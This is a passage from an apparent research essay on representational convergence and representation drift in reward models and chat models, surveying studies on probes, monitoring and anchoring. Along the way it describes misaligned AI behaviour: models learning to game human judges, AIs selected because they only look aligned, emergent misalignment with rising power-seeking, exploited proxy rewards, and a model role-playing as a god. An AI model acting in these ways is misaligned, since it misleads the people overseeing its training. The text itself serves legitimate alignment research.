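They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

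You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the measures in this comparison differ in two ways: their scale and whether they compare distances. They therefore devised a large-scale measure that does not compare distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which joins all the items using the shortest possible set of links, and counts the links that two trees share. Agreement on links generally rose with capability even after the correction. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both between close neighbours and across the whole tree. The convergence therefore extends beyond close neighbours, but it is mostly in which items are related and much less in how far apart they are.

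This matters for rewards because a score depends on distances. Two networks could represent the same answers as similar but place them at different distances along the direction a read-out uses. The same read-out would then produce different reward gaps, which would lead to a different policy.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted another's correctness 66% of the time, but removing the information behind these predictions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but barely use it.

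The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe may have found too little information for its removal to matter. The high similarity is also hard to interpret, because untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612 in the same comparison. The measure was also linear CKA without the correction for width, though width can't easily explain the drop between earlier and later layers, since a model's layers are normally equally wide.

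Similarity also doesn't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. If something in a network responds both to horses and to cows seen in the dark, it could represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it could represent "horse or dark cow" and make none. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show which is true. Similarly, two reward models could agree perfectly because both track confident tone.

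Most of this research concerns networks trained on human-made images and text, so shared data may explain some of the convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, which are closer to the world-model of an agent with goals. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes comparing networks with brain activity, a more direct test of whether they share human concepts. If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, larger models and those trained on more kinds of data should match brain activity better. None of these comparisons includes a learner with a world-model far better than ours. Reward models built on different base models also still differ in how they value love and freedom.

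### Fairness, consent and honesty

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, coins, dogs and trees as examples, and rarely considers concepts such as friendship or loyalty. It proposes a wider set of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. Fairness and consent are not on the list, but the two conditions can help assess them.

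Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two halves of a large company's payroll. Either half is enough to work out how the company sets pay, for instance that it pays women 10% less than men in the same job. Once you know that rule, you can learn little more about one half from the other, so the rule is approximately a natural latent. Two people could agree on every prediction about the payroll and still disagree about whether the rule is fair, if one believes in equal pay for equal work and the other in pay according to need.

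Alternatively, X₁ and X₂ could be the judgements of two halves of a population about what is fair. What that population calls fair is then approximately a natural latent, and an AI that predicts people well would probably learn it. But this latent describes people's judgements, so an AI that pursued it would repeat any mistakes they share, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example.

Consent has a different weakness. Let X₁ be what a patient says before an operation and X₂ what she says about it a year later. Either one usually shows whether she consented. But if she agreed because of a threat she still fears, both may look like consent, so redundancy fails in a case where the concept matters most. Adding other evidence to each observable, such as records of what people told her, might restore redundancy.

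Demski's example of depression may instead fail the mediation condition. If poor sleep directly worsens mood, sleep and mood remain correlated among people whose depression is equally severe, so severity doesn't fully explain the correlation.

In the comments on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, one reader asked whether an ant trap is dishonest, since it makes ants carry home poison as food. Most people would say no, because they don't think of the trap as communication, and a far more capable AI might think of its dealings with people the same way. Another reader contrasted an ambush in war with a false white flag. Both deceive the enemy, but the false surrender abuses a signal that both sides want to keep reliable. This suggests that honesty could be natural among agents that need to trust one another's signals, but it gives less reason to expect honesty from an AI that doesn't need to trust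 ours.

### Alignment by default

If human values do have a simple representation in a network, ordinary training might be enough to make an AI pursue them. Wentworth set out this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). His argument has four steps:

1. Any model that predicts people well contains their values in some form. Even a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain them, but nobody could use them as a goal without knowing how to find them.
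2. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they rely on summaries. Trees are messy products of evolution, yet some networks represent them with a single neuron or direction.
3. "Human" is a natural concept in the same way, and values are part of it, much as branching patterns are part of the concept of a tree. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad range of predictive systems represent human values simply.
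4. A second learner with access to such a system can fit data about what people want by using its representation of human values. If that representation exists, Wentworth gives a 10% to 20% chance that this route leads to an aligned AI.

Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He puts the long-term chance at perhaps half that. The estimates are personal judgements from 2020, but the procedure resembles the standard one for reward models.

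Wentworth's main worry about the fourth step is that the data record the output of some process for collecting judgements, and human values only approximate that process. The data must be good enough to direct the learner to human values, but too poor for it to discover that modelling the process works better. He accepts that there may be no data that satisfy both requirements.

A rough calculation shows why more data could make this worse. Suppose judges make predictable mistakes in 5% of comparisons and are otherwise right. A model of what people value has to treat the mistakes as random, which takes 0.29 extra bits per comparison compared with a model of the judges that predicts them. If describing the judges' habits takes an extra 5,000 bits, the model of the judges becomes the shorter explanation after about 17,500 comparisons. The advantage of modelling the judges grows with every comparison,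 although networks don't literally search for the shortest explanation.

The problem remains if developers try several training methods and keep the AI that seems to behave best, because this selects for AIs that look aligned. Wentworth considers this selection the most likely way for his scenario to fail.

### Concepts without a faithful translation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher far more pessimistic than Wentworth, expects advanced AI to think in concepts very unlike ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers an extreme case in which a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's concepts is too long to fit inside the AI. The AI could then neither hold human values as its goal nor reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it wanted to keep humans around, it might replace them with something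 that met its own definition of "human". In a milder version, the translation fits but is long, so training would have to instil it very precisely. Wentworth gives a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand", since an AI might have nothing like human effort. He puts human values in this group.

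One commenter answered that predicting people requires a model of what they value, including the ideals they fail to live up to, just as it is easier to predict students' mistakes in mathematics if you know the right answer. This is a good reason to expect some representation of human values in a model trained on human writing, where people constantly describe their feelings and aims. The argument is weaker for situations nobody has written about, where the AI would have to extend the concept itself. The commenter also saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to relate to this representation in a way people would like.

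Yudkowsky's other concern is that machine learning may not reliably direct an AI towards an intended goal, even if one of the AI's concepts matches that goal well. He suspects that this concern explains more of his disagreement with Wentworth than the first does. Wentworth doubts that, because he doesn't expect that kind of training to direct an AI reliably either.

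## How a concept's representation shifts inside a trained network

Even if a concept survives a change of world-model, the way the network encodes it can change, and so can the set of cases the encoding marks. Either change is called representation drift. A read-out fitted to the old encoding may then give the wrong scores. Some kinds of drift leave every score unchanged, while others can reverse a reward model's rankings.

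### The angle between a concept and a read-out

Suppose an accurate answer adds a vector c of length 1 to a reward model's representation h. The read-out vector w has length 2 and points the same way as c, so accuracy adds w · c = 2 to the score. If c turns away from w by an angle θ while w stays fixed, accuracy adds only 2 cos θ.

| Angle between c and w | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
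| Points added for accuracy | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability that an accurate answer beats an otherwise identical inaccurate one | 88% | 85% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

A turn of 60 degrees halves the reward for accuracy, and a turn of 120 degrees makes accuracy lower the score. The same turn can also make the score depend on something that didn't affect it before. In the earlier toy model, h contains one number for accuracy and one for tone, and w gives accuracy a weight of 2 and tone a weight of 0. If the whole representation turns by 60 degrees one way, accuracy adds 1 and a confident tone adds 1.73. A right, hedged answer then beats a wrong, confident one 33% of the time, down from 88%. If the representation turns the other way, a confident tone subtracts 1.73.

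None of this happens if training turns w by the same 60 degrees, so a large angle between a concept's old and new directions doesn't show that the scores have changed.

The direction can also stay where it is while different cases fall on its positive side. Here c still marks most accurate answers and w still points along it, but the network now adds c to certain false answers too. Realigning w with c can't help, because the two are already aligned. These changes leave different traces in probes and scores:

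| What changes | Probe fitted earlier | Newly fitted probe | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction moves and the read-out follows | May get worse | Works | Stay the same |
| The direction moves and the read-out doesn't | May get worse | Works | Respond less to the concept, or in reverse |
| The direction stays but marks different cases | Fails only on the affected cases | Works if the network also encodes the concept elsewhere | Are wrong for the affected cases |

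### The argument that drift changes values

The worry about drift combines four claims:

1. A network's scores or choices depend on a read-out from its representation of a concept.
2. Further training or a new context changes that representation.
3. The read-out does not change to match.
4. Nothing else corrects the result.

If all four claims hold, a network can come to value something other than the concept it learned to value, even if nobody changes the comparisons. There is a serious objection to each claim.

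**Dependence on the concept.** A network may represent a concept that hardly affects its scores. *reward-lens* (2026) reports measurements of six concept directions in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.34 with w, and adding one unit of it to the activations raised the score by about 1. In ArmoRM, no concept's cosine exceeded 0.08, and adding the directions barely changed the scores. Wang and colleagues found that some responses were not close to the typical representations for any of the six qualities they studied, and concluded that the basis for those responses' scores remains uncertain.

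Skywork's agreement direction has a cosine of 0.34 with w, which is an angle of 70 degrees, so real concept directions can start far from w. Turning this direction 20 degrees directly away from w would remove its effect on the score, while turning it 20 degrees directly towards w would almost double the effect. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a 20-degree turn in a random direction would be almost entirely sideways to w, and would reduce the effect by only about 6%.

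Training and context change how a network represents concepts, but the size of the change varies greatly between studies and is very small for some concepts.

The claim that the read-out stays the same when the representation shifts is the weakest one for an ordinary reward model, because training adjusts both together. When c turned by 60 degrees in the example, the probability given to the right choice fell from 88% to 73%, and the loss rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The next training steps would reduce that loss by turning w towards c, turning c back, or both.

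Training makes this correction only for concepts that the comparisons test. Suppose developers retrain a reward model only on coding comparisons, and its representation of medical accuracy changes direction as a side effect. This doesn't raise the loss on any pair in the new data, so training doesn't adjust the read-out to match. The claim is also more plausible when the read-out is fixed, as with a reward probe applied to the activations of a policy that is still training.

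Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder that defines their reward model's features and trained a new linear read-out on top. This keeps the definition of each feature constant while the read-out learns. If the layers below the autoencoder kept training, though, the texts that activate each feature could still change.

A reward model's score usually combines several signs of quality, so it may not change much when one of them drifts. Developers can also correct drift by retesting and retraining the model. These tests are good at detecting a general loss of accuracy, but can miss drift that affects only one topic or one kind of conversation.

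### Drift within a conversation

Only the input can shift the representations in a frozen reward model. The most detailed evidence that input can do this comes from a chat model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

The researchers prepared yes/no questions, and "yes" was the correct answer to half of them. Some were generic questions whose answers no conversation should affect, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). The researchers supplied both answers to every question and recorded the model's activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". This let them see how the model represented each answer, including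 the one it would not have given.

They then fitted a probe to the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, keeping 10% of the questions for testing. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

For example, if the probe gives "No" a score of 2 and "Yes" a score of −1 on the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe mostly ranks the wrong answers as more factual.

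In a short test conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one that places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The same reversals appeared, with more noise, in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

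In ordinary chats, the factual answer is also the expected one. The probe could therefore have learned to detect expected answers, so the shift may not be a change in how the model represents facts. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new probe that also had to mark factual answers correctly on opposite day, and used it in their main experiments.

The next two conversations were longer, and the researchers replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the assistant's lines. In the first, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, written by another language model, an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

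The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Once the probe could detect factuality at all, about a third of the way through the network, the pattern was similar in the later layers. The model's own answers changed too, as this table of the share it got right shows:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
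|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

A developer who checked only general facts would have seen almost nothing wrong. The chakra conversation also damaged answers about the model's identity, so the effect can spread beyond the topic of the conversation.

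The results for chakras are easier to interpret than those for consciousness because the chakra questions have less ambiguous answers, which is why the researchers included that conversation. Nobody can check whether a language model has qualia, so for consciousness "factual" means agreeing with the answer the researchers chose.

Gemma's representations shifted in a similar way when the researchers gave it only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on who wrote the replies. The effect was somewhat weaker in a smaller Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. One with 4 billion showed little reliable change, perhaps because it follows long contexts less well.

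The researchers also steered the model by adding a separate direction to its activations just before it answered. They had fitted this direction to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding it made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, it made "Yes" less likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it made "Yes" more likely both before and after the conversation. An intervention that works in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another.

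### A shifted concept or a new role

The results could mean that the direction stopped marking facts, or that it never quite did. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the model's representations adapt to whichever character it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, Gemma's representations swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message.

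When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved partway back towards the correct answers. Stories labelled as fiction changed the margin far less than the conversations did. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed it, and one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it a little more.

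The direction may mark what is true according to the current speaker. That speaker is normally a truthful assistant, so its claims match the facts. If so, the probe learned a correlate of truth, just as a reward model can learn tone instead of accuracy, and the concept itself did not drift. The opposite-day examples weren't varied enough to separate the speaker's claims from the facts. Alternatively, the direction originally marked facts and came to mark something else for these topics. A probe fitted to conversations with many characters would help decide between these explanations. If a single direction separated true from false answers whoever was speaking, the network would have a stable representation of truth that the original probe had missed.

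Under either explanation, a read-out that rewarded this direction would give high scores to false claims about chakras, but the remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the direction tracks the speaker, the comparisons need more variety. If the direction's meaning changes, more variety helps only if some encoding of truth stays stable across contexts.

Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that these representations cause the model's answers. They recorded activations after supplying an answer, but ran the steering experiments at a different position in the text. They tested few conversations, and the questions themselves may have shifted the model's role.

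They didn't test reward models either. Reward models may show a similar effect, since they usually start from chat models and always process text that something else wrote, as in the replayed conversations. But reward training might make the speaker's role less important. An easy test would be to put true and false answers at the end of the chakra conversation and score them with several reward models.

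Existing work shows that changes in the input can shift a frozen reward model's features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls a feature unstable if a change that preserves meaning greatly alters how much the feature differs, on average, between the two responses in a pair. In the most extreme case, which involved reward models trained on deliberately poisoned data, adding one meaningless word to the prompt reversed the models' rankings even though the responses were the same. Because this fault was planted, the result doesn't show how context normally affects a reward model.

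### Drift through further training

Further training can rotate a concept's direction a long way while a probe fitted before that training remains useful. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. The prompts included pairs that shared alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He applied each probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The reasoning model had learned from another model's written reasoning.

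The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. The chance that a random unsafe prompt outscored a random safe one was 88% to 93% on the base models, and it changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 percentage points.

By the cosine rule, rotation alone would have left the probes applied to the reasoning models with 82% to 86% of the available separation between the two groups, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the probe's output. He also found that the size of the angle did not predict the change in accuracy, so he recommends testing an old probe directly on the new model.

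Scores can shift even when their ranking is preserved. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. An equal shift in all of a reward model's scores wouldn't change its rankings, but it would matter to a developer who filtered training data with a fixed score cutoff.

Other training, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), reduced fixed probes to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps. Undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift, and correcting all of it required stretching some directions relative to others. Another training objective in the same study removed information from the activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, so refitting could not have restored the missing information.

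Reinforcement learning may cause less drift than either of these. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes still worked on a trained policy's activations. However, neither study's training rewarded changes to the activations themselves.

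### Which concepts move

Drift seems to be larger for the concepts that training targets. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with versions given further training. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and interventions based on it transferred between them. The refusal direction differed and transferred poorly, which makes sense because the further training teaches models what to refuse. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a chat model fine-tuned to have particular personality traits. Its activations differed from the original model's on a personality questionnaire, but not significantly on mathematics problems.

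This is only partly reassuring for reward models, because the concepts that preference training targets, which people want the score to track, may move the most. But the comparisons also test these concepts, so training has the best chance of keeping the read-out in line with them.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning as suppressing behaviour quickly while the representations behind it drift slowly. The researchers fine-tune networks on artificial sequences that no longer use some of the original rules, fit a probe to sequences with the remaining rules, and test it on sequences with the deleted ones. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the others. Developers could use the same approach to check what happens to a concept that new comparisons no longer cover.

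*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) follows four traits through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, in its writing and when it shows the opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but adding them to the finished chat model's activations still strengthened the traits.

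A fixed read-out aligned with the early direction would have lost about 70% of its response to the trait by the end of pretraining. Early vectors can still work for steering because part of each one points along the final direction, and a strong enough push along that part can be sufficient, so successful steering is not strong evidence that the direction is stable. After pretraining, the largest fall in evil and sycophantic behaviour came with direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training on comparisons without a reward model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training mainly strengthens or weakens traits while leaving their directions in place.

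### Trait directions as a warning sign

Movement along fixed trait directions can help predict how fine-tuning will change behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned four chat models on datasets that included harmful medical advice, insecure code and ordinary mathematics.

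Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations h̄. The movement along a trait's direction d since the start of training is

movement = h̄(now) · d − h̄(start) · d.

A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers, and flagged a checkpoint if it predicted more than 6%. On datasets not used to calibrate it, it missed about four of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, its first flag came before or just as the answers of the model being trained crossed the threshold.

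Most of the movement followed one pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness decreased and power-seeking increased. Harmless fine-tuning also caused drift. In two of the chat models, training on mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Distance along the main pattern did not reliably predict misalignment either. Two runs of the same model moved almost equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, and distinguishing them required the full set of seven numbers.

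These measurements assume the original directions keep their meaning. Nghiem and colleagues did not check whether the direction for honesty still marked honesty after fine-tuning, so their results show where activations moved but not whether the concepts' representations moved too. Their good predictions suggest the old directions remained informative over fairly short training runs. The researchers expect that other models or longer training may require recalibration.

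### Anchoring a reward model's representation

The best evidence on reward models themselves comes from an attempt to limit drift. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a small reward model on preference data, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. This imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are. They then tested the larger model on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

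Their method, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the larger model as it was before reward training. It adds a penalty for moving away from that copy:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the two models' activations).

The distance is calculated only over the words of the responses and, in the main version, only at the last layer, which feeds the scalar head. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly with Llama 3.1 8B as the larger model and training data from HelpSteer3.

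| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that supplied the labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Larger model, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Larger model, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Larger model trained on the dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Anchoring helped on all three datasets, most of all on Anthropic Helpful. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen models, though, the anchored model scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of both the small model and ordinary training. Averaged over all the transfers, ordinary training left the larger model 6.4 points behind one trained on the target dataset's own labels, and anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points. A gap of 5.2 points remained even when the model trained on its source dataset's own labels, so most of the gap did not come from the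 small model's mistakes.

Le and colleagues also measured how far the representations moved from the original model. Drift was greatest in the middle and final layers, and anchoring generally reduced it. Of the three penalty strengths they tried, the strongest produced the least drift but lower accuracy than the weakest. Less drift is not always better, because a reward model has to change its representations somewhat to learn the task.

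To find out whether the problem was in the representation or only in the read-out, they froze the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a new linear probe to each with the dataset's own labels. The probe on the anchored model was more accurate than the one on the ordinary model by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. Refitting the ordinary model's read-out would therefore not have closed the gap, because its representation had become less useful for predicting preferences, at least for a linear read-out.

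This does not yet show that a valued concept drifted, because the probe predicted overall preferences, which combine accuracy, tone, length and much else. The datasets also differed in prompts, writing styles and labelling methods, and Le and colleagues don't claim that drift was the only cause of poor transfer. On UltraFeedback, penalising changes to the model's weights instead of its activations worked even better than anchoring, though it did much worse on Anthropic Helpful. Part of anchoring's benefit may therefore come from restricting training in general.

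The penalty also discourages changes perpendicular to w, which can't affect the score, as much as changes that reverse a preference. Like the regulariser that keeps a reward model able to write text, it might also preserve inherited preferences.

### Following a concept and its score together

A direct test of the drift argument would follow a reward model through training and measure both its scores and its representation of a particular concept. We searched for a study that does this and found none. *reward-lens* relates concepts to scores, but only in finished models. Le and colleagues compare representations before and after training without tracking a particular concept.

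*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies a policy that may learn to exploit a flawed reward, using a design that other researchers could adapt. The researchers assemble a fixed set of solutions, including some that score well on both the flawed reward and a more reliable one. They define concept vectors at one reference checkpoint and measure the same solutions at every other checkpoint. Because the inputs never change, any change in the measurements must come from the model.

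For a reward model, the fixed set could contain right and wrong answers in confident and hedged versions. At each checkpoint, researchers would record the score gap between right and wrong answers, the angle between the accuracy direction and w, and the accuracy of both the original probe and a new one. If the score gap held steady while the original probe failed, that would suggest that the read-out had adjusted to the concept's new representation. If the gap shrank while a new probe still worked, the read-out would not have fully adjusted.
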